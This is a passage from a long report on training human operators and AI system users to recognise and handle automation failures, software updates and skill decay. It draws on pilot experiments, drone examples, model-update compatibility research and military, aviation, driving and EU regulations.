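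Casner and his co-authors did not report checking that the pilots were actually surprised, but Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did check in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They had 20 airline pilots recover from the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly adjusted the trim to raise the nose. To hide the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots that this part of the session was about motion illusions, and had them rate their sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began.

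The pilots had practised stall recovery earlier in the same session, but they still had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them. Some of that difficulty may have arisen because the deception involved looking away from the instruments.

Training can help most with this kind of failure, because the team already knows the right response. The instructor can trigger the drone's wobble without notice during an exercise about something else, such as radio procedure. This takes little more effort than an announced drill, and the operator has to recognise the problem before she can solve it.

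People may need different practice for a loud bang than for a puzzling instrument reading. Researchers call the stress reaction to a sudden threat "startle" and a mismatch with expectations "surprise". In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight short scenarios, including a lightning strike and a display that went black. In short blocks, including one around each event, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked once for odd ones and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but surprise was not significantly associated with response speed. The task measured pilots' spare attention, so the result does not show that surprised pilots understood the fault.

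### Practising variety for new combinations

In 2018, the same Dutch research group tested whether varied practice prepares pilots for a combination they have never seen. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with a failed engine or a faulty rudder, about half an hour of flying in all.

Ten pilots had predictable practice. They knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated nearly identical runs in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would fail. For them, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed. After the first run of each pair, the researchers explained the fault to these pilots, so both groups learned the same solutions.

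In the main test, the right engine began to lose power while the aircraft was accelerating along the runway. The left engine faltered briefly during the climb, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised landing in that state. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so adding power to the good engine could roll the aircraft out of control.

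| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage spent balancing the engines usefully | 46% | 18% |
| How easy the problem was to understand (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

All the differences tested here were statistically significant, including the difference in landings (p = 0.002). The pilots with varied runs had taken longer to identify faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in practice might have chosen the worse one.

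The experiment also included a fault unrelated to anything the pilots had practised, an airspeed reading that became steadily less accurate. The varied group identified it after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136, which was not a significant difference. Variety apparently helped pilots understand uneven thrust, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The test involved so few pilots that it could have missed a modest benefit, and it took place on the same day as the practice.

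Later experiments have tested related methods. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (2024), Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues gave 45 private and other non-airline pilots two hours of training on an autopilot whose sensors and other parts could fail. One group learned each fault and its solution in advance, another had to work them out alone, and a third worked them out with two hints. Everyone was then told the solution and flew the scenario again.

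Four of the six test faults were new. Pilots who had received hints were significantly more likely than either other group to diagnose the faults correctly. A drone instructor might similarly ask "What does the drone's position depend on?" before revealing that the camera has failed. Letting trainees struggle without help seems less useful, since they may never discover the principle they are supposed to learn.

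Research on surgical training offers some support from outside aviation. In *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, trainees who practised four basic keyhole-surgery tasks in random order did better than those who organised their own practice. However, people who organise their own practice may also mix their tasks, so this comparison differs from the cockpit one.

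Instructors may also need to let a problem develop. Landman (2023) compared pilots who responded to a stall immediately in training with pilots who delayed their response, and concluded that experiencing the stall as it progressed helped, even though waiting broke the normal procedure. An operator who always takes over at the drone's first wobble might likewise benefit from seeing in a simulator what happens if she doesn't.

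### When no known procedure fits

Checklists cannot cover everything, because an aircraft with more automation has more possible states. A literature review published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority therefore favours teaching adaptable skills over training for every eventuality, though it could not establish how widely trainers had adopted the methods it describes. One such skill is following a short routine when a situation makes no sense.

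In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots a routine called COOL. The pilot calms down with a deep breath, observes and reads out the basic instruments, outlines what might be wrong, and leads by making a plan and acting on it. Another 12 practised handling the same faults as the first group, but without the routine. All 24 then faced four new problems, including a wing flap that stuck on one side and cargo that slid towards the tail and pushed the nose up.

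Pilots who had learned COOL made significantly better decisions, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. Some used the routine at the wrong moment, although the researchers had told them to control the aircraft first. A drone operator has the advantage that she can often back the drone into a clear room before she starts to think, so her routine should begin with that step.

Pilots in this experiment used the full routine 90% of the time, but they had just practised it and had a reminder attached to the control column. *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test during regular airline training, in which pilots were taught a different method by video and only 18.4% of 38 pilots used it. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed airline pilots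 about their experience with such a method in operation. It describes a "startle paradox", in which the techniques are hardest to apply when they would help most, and suggests making the method shorter and simpler.

These experiments can show how people respond to a fault they don't expect, but they can't fully show whether training prepares a team for failures nobody imagined, because the researchers had to imagine every fault they used. Training may help an operator notice that the drone is no longer behaving as she expects, gain some time and call for help, but it can't give her a solution that depends on a fact nobody knows.

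### Faults in the system and changes around it

Team members also have to divide the work of diagnosing a failure. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Team Interaction for Adaptive Training and Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish failures that start inside the system from those that start in the task environment. They concluded from two failures in pilot tests with a human-autonomy drone team that members need to know their own roles and practice coordinating with each other. They also wanted developers to build better coordination into the software teammate.

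If one of the search drone's motors fails, the operator has to know whether the drone can still fly and who can retrieve it. If a ceiling falls and blocks the route, she has to know who can see another way in, and the drone has to send her its last reliable picture. Both events require knowledge and coordination, so an instructor should not train only one of these for faults in the drone and only the other for changes around it.

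The 2019 paper was exploratory and did not compare courses. In the later experiment by Johnson and colleagues, coordination training did not help teams handle equipment failures, so teams may also need perturbation training.

Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose exercises for soldiers who operate a group of surveillance drones. Trainees would first learn what the drones can do in simple and complex surroundings, and in slowly and rapidly changing ones. They would then see how the drones' need for help changes with conditions, and finally plan and run missions in which conditions get harder and then easier again. The easier stretches would let trainees practise returning work to the drones. The researchers have proposed an experiment but have not yet reported results.

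### How to make scenarios

Fault injection is the simplest method. An instructor or a script freezes the drone's picture, delays its controls or stops a motor, preferably at a random moment. Ten faults give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so even a short list produces more combinations than a trainee can practise.

Software can search for the combinations that make the system fail. It simulates a mission, measures how close the drone came to failing (for example, its smallest distance from a wall), changes the draught or the timing slightly, and keeps the changes that bring the drone closer to a crash. Some methods, such as adaptive stress testing, also favour likely events. Otherwise the search might settle on a draught that would crash any drone but that no building could produce, and the team would learn nothing useful from it.

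Engineers can retrain the drone's software on the failures the search finds, and the operator can practise handling those that remain. But the search finds only the kinds of failure its score measures, so a score based on distance from walls will not uncover missed casualties.

Records of near misses can contain events that no engineer would have listed as a possible failure. An instructor can recreate the minutes before things went wrong but set them in a different building, so that trainees do not recognise the case. This works only if people fully report what happened, which the captain on the flight before the Lion Air crash did not do.

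Exercises can also mix real and simulated participants, which armed forces call live, virtual and constructive training. "Live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people and machines. Real firefighters could search a training building while the operator flies a simulated drone through a digital copy of it and software plays a second crew. The real people will misunderstand messages and take wrong turns that nobody scripted, so the exercise can produce new combinations of problems.

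### What a simulator leaves out

Zacharias and colleagues saw simulation as the practical way to rehearse compromised behaviour, but a simulator contains only the failures its makers can represent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, simulator training for pilots' type certificates historically covered only the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which an aircraft ordinarily flies.

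Extending that range is hard because engineers usually build a simulator to match measurements from the real aircraft. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* explains that data from fully developed stalls may be difficult to obtain. Where collecting flight data is impractical, the paper considers a combination of computer calculations, wind-tunnel data and expert opinion feasible. Pilots can then practise stalls that would be unsafe to practise in an airliner, but they learn from the engineers' best estimate of how the aircraft would behave.

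Suppose the makers of the drone simulator represent smoke as a grey layer over the picture, which clears as soon as the simulated drone leaves the smoke. Real smoke may leave soot on the lens, so that the real drone continues to miss casualties in clean air. If the makers don't know about the soot, more simulated flights will not reveal it, and the operator may learn from those flights to trust the drone again too soon.

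Software that learns in the simulator has the same problem. Engineers often vary the simulated smoke, light and camera noise far beyond what they expect, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range. This helps when the simulator has the right variables but the wrong values, but not when it leaves out a variable such as soot. Flights with the real drone in real smoke might reveal the omission, although they cost more and cover fewer conditions.

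### What 300 runs without a failure prove

Suppose the drone team completes 300 runs, drawn at random from real operating conditions, without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 4.9%, and higher rates make it smaller. After 300 clean runs, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

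The limit applies to the whole mix of conditions and is much weaker for any condition that makes up only a small part of the mix.

| Condition | Clean runs | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 300 | 1% |
| Smoke | 60 | 4.9% |
| Smoke and a lost video link | 6 | 39% |
| Plaster dust | 0 | 100% |

The result gives no evidence about plaster dust, because no run included it. Another 2,700 clean runs from the same conditions would lower the overall limit to about 0.1% but leave the limit for dust at 100%. Random sampling can also easily miss rare conditions. A condition that occurs on one mission in 1,000 has a 74% chance of appearing in none of the 300 runs.

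Engineers cannot use scenarios from an automated search to estimate how often the drone will fail on real missions, because the software chose them for being difficult. A drone that fails in half of them may still fail very rarely on real missions. Engineers need one set of runs to look for failures and a separate random set to estimate how often they occur. If the random set came from a simulator, the estimate also assumes that the simulator is accurate.

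The same arithmetic limits what an instructor can conclude about a person. An operator who handles ten randomly chosen surprise drills correctly could still fail in as many as 26% of such drills, at the same level of confidence. The instructor can't repeat the ten drills to get a better estimate, because the operator now knows what is coming.

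## How long does training stay valid?

An operator who passes every surprise drill has shown that she can handle those drills with one version of the drone at one time. That result can go out of date if engineers update the drone, its software keeps learning during use, or she forgets her training.

### When a better drone makes a worse team

In the earlier example, the drone was right in only 55% of smoke cases. The operator was right 75% of the time, so the operator took over in smoke and the team scored 91%. Now the engineers release an update that makes the drone right in 90% of cases, with or without smoke, up from an average of 87%.

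If nobody tells the operator about the update, she keeps taking over in smoke, where the drone is now more accurate than she is. The team's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%. Retraining her to rely on the drone everywhere raises it to 90%, still less than before the update. The old drone made most of its mistakes in smoke, where she knew to step in, but the new one's mistakes are spread over all the rooms, so she can't tell which reports to doubt.

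A different update with the same average would have avoided this:

| Version | Clear air | Smoke | Drone's average | Team if she still takes over in smoke | Team after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drone | 95% | 55% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Equally accurate everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Better only in smoke | 95% | 70% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

With the third version, taking over in smoke is still the right habit, so she needs no retraining.

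### Measuring compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned to rely on. The compatibility score is

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 100% means that the update introduces no new errors. In 100 rooms, 20 of them smoky, the old drone is right in 87. The version that is equally accurate everywhere is right in four fewer clear rooms, so it could keep at most 83 of those 87 right answers, a score of 95%. If the two versions' mistakes overlapped as little as possible, it would keep only 77, a score of 89%.

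The score counts every error an update introduces equally, but a new error in smoke does no harm if the operator ignores the drone there. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore also defines compatibility with one person's mental model. An update meets this definition if it is right in every case where the old version was right and that person trusts the machine. Developers with many users can rarely check this for each user, so they have to use the general score.

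Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game with the AI adviser Marvin again to test whether compatibility matters to real people. Players had 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin's errors kept the same pattern, while for others the pattern narrowed, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares. A third group got a new pattern that included objects Marvin used to judge correctly. Updates that added no new errors raised scores, but the third group did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn its errors again.

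New errors were expensive because accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, while accepting good advice earned 4. A player who knew the old error pattern exactly would accept 80% of the advice and earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. If she kept relying on that pattern after the update and all of Marvin's new errors fell outside it, her average would drop to 0.2 cents. With a smaller penalty, the same update might have done little harm.

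Ordinary machine learning does not ensure that a new model is compatible with the old one. In one study, researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared them on three prediction tasks. With logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the second model was better at all three. But it kept only 72% of the first model's right answers about who would reoffend, 66% about who would fail to repay a loan, and 40% about which hospital patients would die.

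Their remedy adds a penalty during training:

L_c = L + λD

L is the usual loss, which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. D is the same loss, counted only for cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, its usual loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2. With λ = 2, the total is 3.6 if the old version got that case right and 1.2 if it got it wrong. Training therefore penalizes losing an old success more than failing to fix an old mistake. In the tests, compatibility could be increased somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more.

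Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported that in some updates more than 60% of answers changed from right to wrong, and reduced the number with an extra trained component. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates within families of small open models. The new version lost between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old one's right answers, depending on the update and the test. On one multiple-choice test, the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lost 29% of the earlier right answers. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the losses were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. Larger models that reason before answering may lose fewer.

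Engineers can sometimes keep both versions. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of three cases, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong. Using both versions would be easier with the drone. If a sensor could reliably detect smoke, the drone could use the old software in clear air and the new software in smoke, and on its own it would be right 94% of the time.

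### When both sides keep learning

A drone that learns on the job keeps changing without a dated release. Imagine that its accuracy in smoke rises by 5 percentage points a week, from 55% to 90%. The operator sees the same number of smoky rooms each week and judges the drone by its whole record. When its accuracy reaches 90%, she will estimate it at 72.5%. She is right 75% of the time herself, so she keeps taking over, even though the drone matched her accuracy after four weeks.

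Keeping training valid is harder when the drone is also learning from its operator. Suppose both try to steer the drone through a doorway. Each learns that the other will try to steer, so next time both give way and the drone hovers. Each then learns that the other gives way, so both try to steer again and they clash. Each has correctly learned what the other did last time, but the other has also changed by the next attempt.

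Taking turns breaks this cycle. If only the operator may change her habits after the first clash, she gives way and the drone keeps steering. The clashes stop, so neither changes again. Slower learning also helps. If she always changes after a clash but the drone does so only one time in ten, the next attempt will go smoothly nine times out of ten.

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proved in 2002 that two programs that would otherwise keep changing strategies in a cycle can settle on stable ones if each learns slowly while it is doing well and quickly while it is doing badly. The proof covered only games with two players and two actions each, and people do not adjust their habits by such a simple rule. NestRL trained Overcooked agents in stages, which was a strict form of turn-taking.

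Moghaddam and Alipour propose two speeds of adaptation for robots on a factory floor. Within a shift, a robot could leave more room around a worker who cuts corners. Engineers would test larger changes alongside the live version before releasing them, and could withdraw them later. The proposal has no test results, and delaying changes means that a drone, for example, would keep making mistakes it could have learned to avoid. A fire service might release fixes for dangerous faults immediately and save everything else for a scheduled update with a briefing.

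### How quickly do people forget?

Operators lose skill without practice, even if the drone never changes. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, the average trainee performed about 1.4 standard deviations below the level reached in training. If scores follow a normal distribution, that is worse than roughly 92% of trainees did at the end of training. Skills that depended mostly on thinking faded more than physical ones.

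Airline pilots show a similar difference. In 2014, Steve Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. After a year, a drone operator might also steer smoothly but be slow to realise what a wobble means. If her refresher covered only manual flying, she would be practising the skill she had kept.

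The best interval between refreshers depends on the skill, and it may need to be short for emergency skills that people seldom use. In a randomised trial of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training, published by Robert Anderson and colleagues in 2019, 58% of health workers who practised every month performed excellent CPR after a year, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year. The monthly group was much smaller than the others, so its figure is the least certain.

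A fire service shouldn't copy those intervals for drones, but it could find its own by testing how operators handle an unannounced wobble at different times after training. If 90% handled it after one month, 80% after three and 60% after six, a service that wanted at least 80% would need refreshers every three months.

Updates can make an operator lose skills faster. Once she relies on the improved drone in smoke, she no longer practises judging smoky rooms from the raw video. She will be out of practice when the image software fails, so her refresher training should include work that the drone now normally does.

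### Assistants that change every few months

People who work with AI assistants may face a new version several times a year, usually without an instructor. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI providers on what they disclose about changes after release, and the average was 44% of the available points. Five providers documented how customers could stay on a fixed version. Only two published a central list of which version each general model name currently stood for. Such a list matters because a provider can replace a model but keep its name, as DeepSeek did when it moved "deepseek-chat" customers to newer models.

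Providers publish release notes, but these rarely disclose what has become worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that developers often fail to revise a system's documentation after an update, and that revised documents may be too general to help with a particular decision. A release note for the drone might correctly list a rise in average accuracy from 87% to 90%. The operator would not learn from this that she should stop taking over in smoke, or that clear-air reports are slightly less reliable. She could learn both if the note had one line for each condition. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a fuller "transition report" that would record how behaviour changed between two versions and what remains unknown.

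An update can make a model worse at things users have come to expect but never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the instructions did not mention it. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An experienced user may have stopped stating such requirements because the old version met them anyway.

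Users don't reliably notice on their own when a system changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people match portraits from the American Civil War using one of two facial recognition models, chosen at random in each of eight rounds. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous round, people were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The newer model was much more accurate, but people found only 63% of the matches in its results, compared with 56% for the older one.

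A change that users know about may have more effect. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied chat logs from 7,955 people and found that the way they phrased requests settled within a few sessions. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. The logs cannot show whether these users learned the new model's weaknesses, but the first days after a release may be a good time to teach people about them.

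*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes closest to testing such retraining. In the experiment, 280 people corrected a software agent in a simple grid game and then, in most groups, decided whether to accept an updated version. Some watched the old and new versions replay the scene they had just corrected. Others watched both versions in the scene where the versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the corrected scene judged correctly 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the scene with the largest score difference.

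This is encouraging evidence for side-by-side demonstrations, although choosing the better version is easier than learning where a new one fails. The drone's old and new versions would differ most in smoke. Seeing that difference would teach the operator to stop taking over in smoke, but she would also need examples from clear air to learn about the new version's mistakes.

An instructor should also check what people do after retraining. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that feedback can change what people say they believe about an AI without changing how much they rely on it. Distrust can also outlast its cause. In experiments described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident errors lowered people's trust over many later interactions. After a faulty update, users may therefore need to see the repaired version succeed before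 they rely on it again.

Users can do some of the checking themselves by keeping a set of tasks that the old version handled well and trying them on the new one. If the new version fails at one in ten such tasks, trying 20 of them gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure, while trying five gives only 41%. Even software developers seem to do this rarely. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined changes to open-source applications whose AI model was being withdrawn, and only 11% of those changes added any code that tested or evaluated the replacement.

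## What do training programmes and rules require today?

Soldiers, airline pilots and the remote staff of robotaxi companies work under rules on what they must learn about their machines, while people who use an AI assistant at work often have to find a new version's weaknesses for themselves. Most of the rules require an organisation to train people or tell them about a system's limits, but few ensure that trainees experience a failure.

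### Weapons that select targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, binds the US armed forces. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Each service must certify that its operators have been trained in what the system can do and in the tactics for using it. The service must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

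The directive defines failure broadly, including software errors, jamming, human mistakes and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A course on limitations could therefore cover many kinds of failure, but no clause requires trainees to practise handling one or to show that they can recognise one coming. A service could comply by recording that each operator had completed a course. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also qualified for duty by performing fixed drills correctly.

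Before some autonomous weapons are deployed, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although the Army would still have to train and certify its crew. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

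The directive's requirements for the machine concern design and testing. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. It must also give clear feedback on its status. The directive does not require the weapon's software to learn about the people who use it.

Once a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the directive requires it to be tested again after any change, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Training only has to be reviewed periodically, so a crew could receive an updated weapon before anyone has revised the course. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed machines, so an army that bought the search drone would not have to follow it.

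### Advice for the people who test the machines

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers unarmed machines, but its advice to testers is not binding. It describes the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

Its list of risks comes close to the idea of mutual mental models. People may misjudge what the system can do, and the system may not anticipate what its human teammates will do. Testers may also not understand how the machine or the person can fail, in which case the team may give the person more to monitor than anyone could manage.

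The guidebook recommends testing teams whose operators are stressed, busy or tired, and warns against relying on questionnaires alone. When a person supervises an autonomous system, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. With the search drone, a tester could blur the camera while the operator is on the radio, then see whether the drone warns her and whether she takes over. This test would show how well her training had worked, but would improve the training only if the testers passed the result to her instructors.

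In another method, failure path testing, testers give software invalid inputs, cut its network connection or limit its memory. They then check that it recovers or fails safely, with a message the user can understand. This tests the software's response to failure but leaves the operator's response largely untested.

The guidebook also describes a hazard analysis that found problems before anything had gone wrong. A team preparing to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already completed the mandatory safety checks. It then examined which commands the people and the software could give, and what would happen if a command came too early, too late or not at all. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between person and software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the change of control safe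 might not have done so. An instructor could use such an analysis to decide which handovers to rehearse.

A US-led 2023 declaration on military AI states the broader principle that people who use or approve a system should be trained to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it. According to the guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed the declaration. China and Russia have not, but that is not evidence of how their armed forces train operators.

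### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, a US Army platoon tried out robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson in Colorado, in exercises that included live fire. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how 12 soldiers prepared in simulators and then on the real vehicles. Eight drove the robotic vehicles or fired those vehicles' weapons from inside a crewed armoured vehicle, and the other four operated the crewed vehicles.

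Four crews took the gunnery test. They needed at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each engagement, and did so in 23 of the 28 engagements reported. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to identify targets and then slow to fire.

The soldiers had little confidence in the vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, their drivers rated them an average of 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability. They did many tasks by hand, even after what Brewer and colleagues call substantial training.

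The soldiers' low trust ratings may have been accurate, so they are not clear evidence that the training failed to build trust. The vehicles were early prototypes, their displays had technical problems, and safety limits kept them slow in autonomous mode. Soldiers who drove by hand may have judged the vehicle correctly. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the soldiers to predict when the vehicle would fail and compare the predictions with what happened.

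The gunners also rated the vehicles' autonomous driving low, at an average of 2.0, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners had picked up the drivers' opinion. If so, one person's bad experience can shape a whole crew's mental model, whether or not the experience is typical.

The exercises trained people and gave the developers feedback for later versions of the vehicles. Brewer and colleagues report only unplanned failures. They want future after-action reviews to include the robotic vehicles, and they planned to use software designed for reviewing teams of people and robots. This would help a crew compare what they thought a vehicle was doing with what it did.

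### Pilots who fly with autonomous systems

The US Air Force is still working out how pilots should fight alongside uncrewed aircraft. In June 2025, it formally set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to develop tactics in simulators and in the air. The aircraft and the tactics can still change in response to what pilots learn, which is harder once a standard course exists. The organisation above such units may change too. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon set deadlines for the proposed command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

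F-16 pilots have had longer to get used to a system that can override them. Since 2014, many of their aircraft have had automatic ground-collision avoidance. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers set it to act only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have reacted, so that it would not interrupt deliberate low flying. They therefore built in a fixed assumption about when pilots react, which the system does not adjust for each individual.

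Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study and published the first year's results in 2017. The pilots generally trusted and accepted the system, and stories about aircraft it had saved contributed to its reputation. But such stories are a poor way to learn the system's limits, because they leave out flights on which it would have failed if anyone had needed it. The interviews measured what pilots thought of the system and did not test whether they could predict when it would not protect them.

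Airline rules go further in making people experience failures. After several fatal stalls, the FAA adopted a rule in 2013 that required airlines to provide extended envelope training by March 2019. Pilots must practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, recovering from full stalls and correcting extreme aircraft attitudes in a simulator with an instructor's guidance. The Air France 447 co-pilots had lacked practice at this kind of flying. However, the rule lists the manoeuvres, so pilots may know what is coming. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study struggled when familiar emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. European crew training rules partly address this by including startle and surprise.

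For everyday flying, the FAA's 2022 guidance on flight-path management advises airlines to teach pilots to manage the aircraft's path and energy at every level of automation, monitor the automation, and keep up their manual flying. The guidance is advisory, so airlines can meet the regulations in other ways.

Both the FAA rule and its guidance deal with conventional automation. For AI in the cockpit, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 that separates AI that assists a person from AI that teams up with one. At the more demanding of its two teaming levels, the person and machine share their awareness of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work. This comes closer than most guidance to recommending a machine that keeps track of its partner. However, the guidance is for designers, and a machine could meet it by following fixed rules, without ever training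 with a pilot.

### Drivers and remote operators

A car buyer usually gets much less preparation than a pilot. Since 2023, a California law has required sellers to give buyers of cars with partial automation a notice describing the feature's functions and limits. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, which European countries apply, similarly requires manufacturers to provide accessible information about the system. Neither rule requires drivers to practise before using the automation.

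Some manufacturers have added their own tests. In 2021, XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, began requiring drivers to watch instructions and pass a quiz before they could use its motorway assistance. A quiz usefully shows that drivers remember the system's limits, but some of the Volvo employees on the test track crashed even though they knew they might have to intervene. Having drivers respond to a simulated failure would be a more realistic check.

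People who supervise automated cars for a living face stricter rules. Regulations that California adopted in 2018 required companies testing such cars to give their test drivers time behind the wheel to learn the system's capabilities and limitations, as well as practice in recovering from hazardous situations. For tests with nobody in the driver's seat, a company had to send the state a description of its training course for remote operators and certify that each operator had completed it.

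Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires manufacturers to offer training to the people who operate a driverless vehicle. The training must explain how the vehicle works and what its technical supervisor does. The supervisor monitors the vehicle remotely and can approve a manoeuvre it proposes or switch the vehicle off.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require safety staff to know the routes and be able to take over in an emergency. Fully driverless taxis can use remote staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. That ratio limits each person's workload, but it doesn't ensure that they recognise a failure in time, especially if two vehicles need help at once.

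Remote assistance requires skills that ordinary driving lessons do not teach. For example, when a robotaxi stops behind a van, a remote assistant may have to tell it whether the van is parked. She has to judge from camera images, without hearing the street or feeling the car move, and she has to know whether the car will check her answer before acting on it. If she wrongly believes it will, a careless answer becomes dangerous. To correct this belief, a course must cover how the car uses her answers as well as how to give them.

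### The EU's rules on literacy and oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to many kinds of work, and three of its articles concern the people who use or supervise AI. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty, so companies now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy but do not have to ensure a particular level. According to its preamble, the original duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

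Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to systems classed as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, notice unexpected behaviour and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

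The 2026 amendment also postponed these duties, as the law firms Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and Cooley (*Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*) explain.

| Duty | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Companies that provide or use AI | Since 2 February 2025, in its softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for oversight and assign competent people (Articles 14 and 26) | Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
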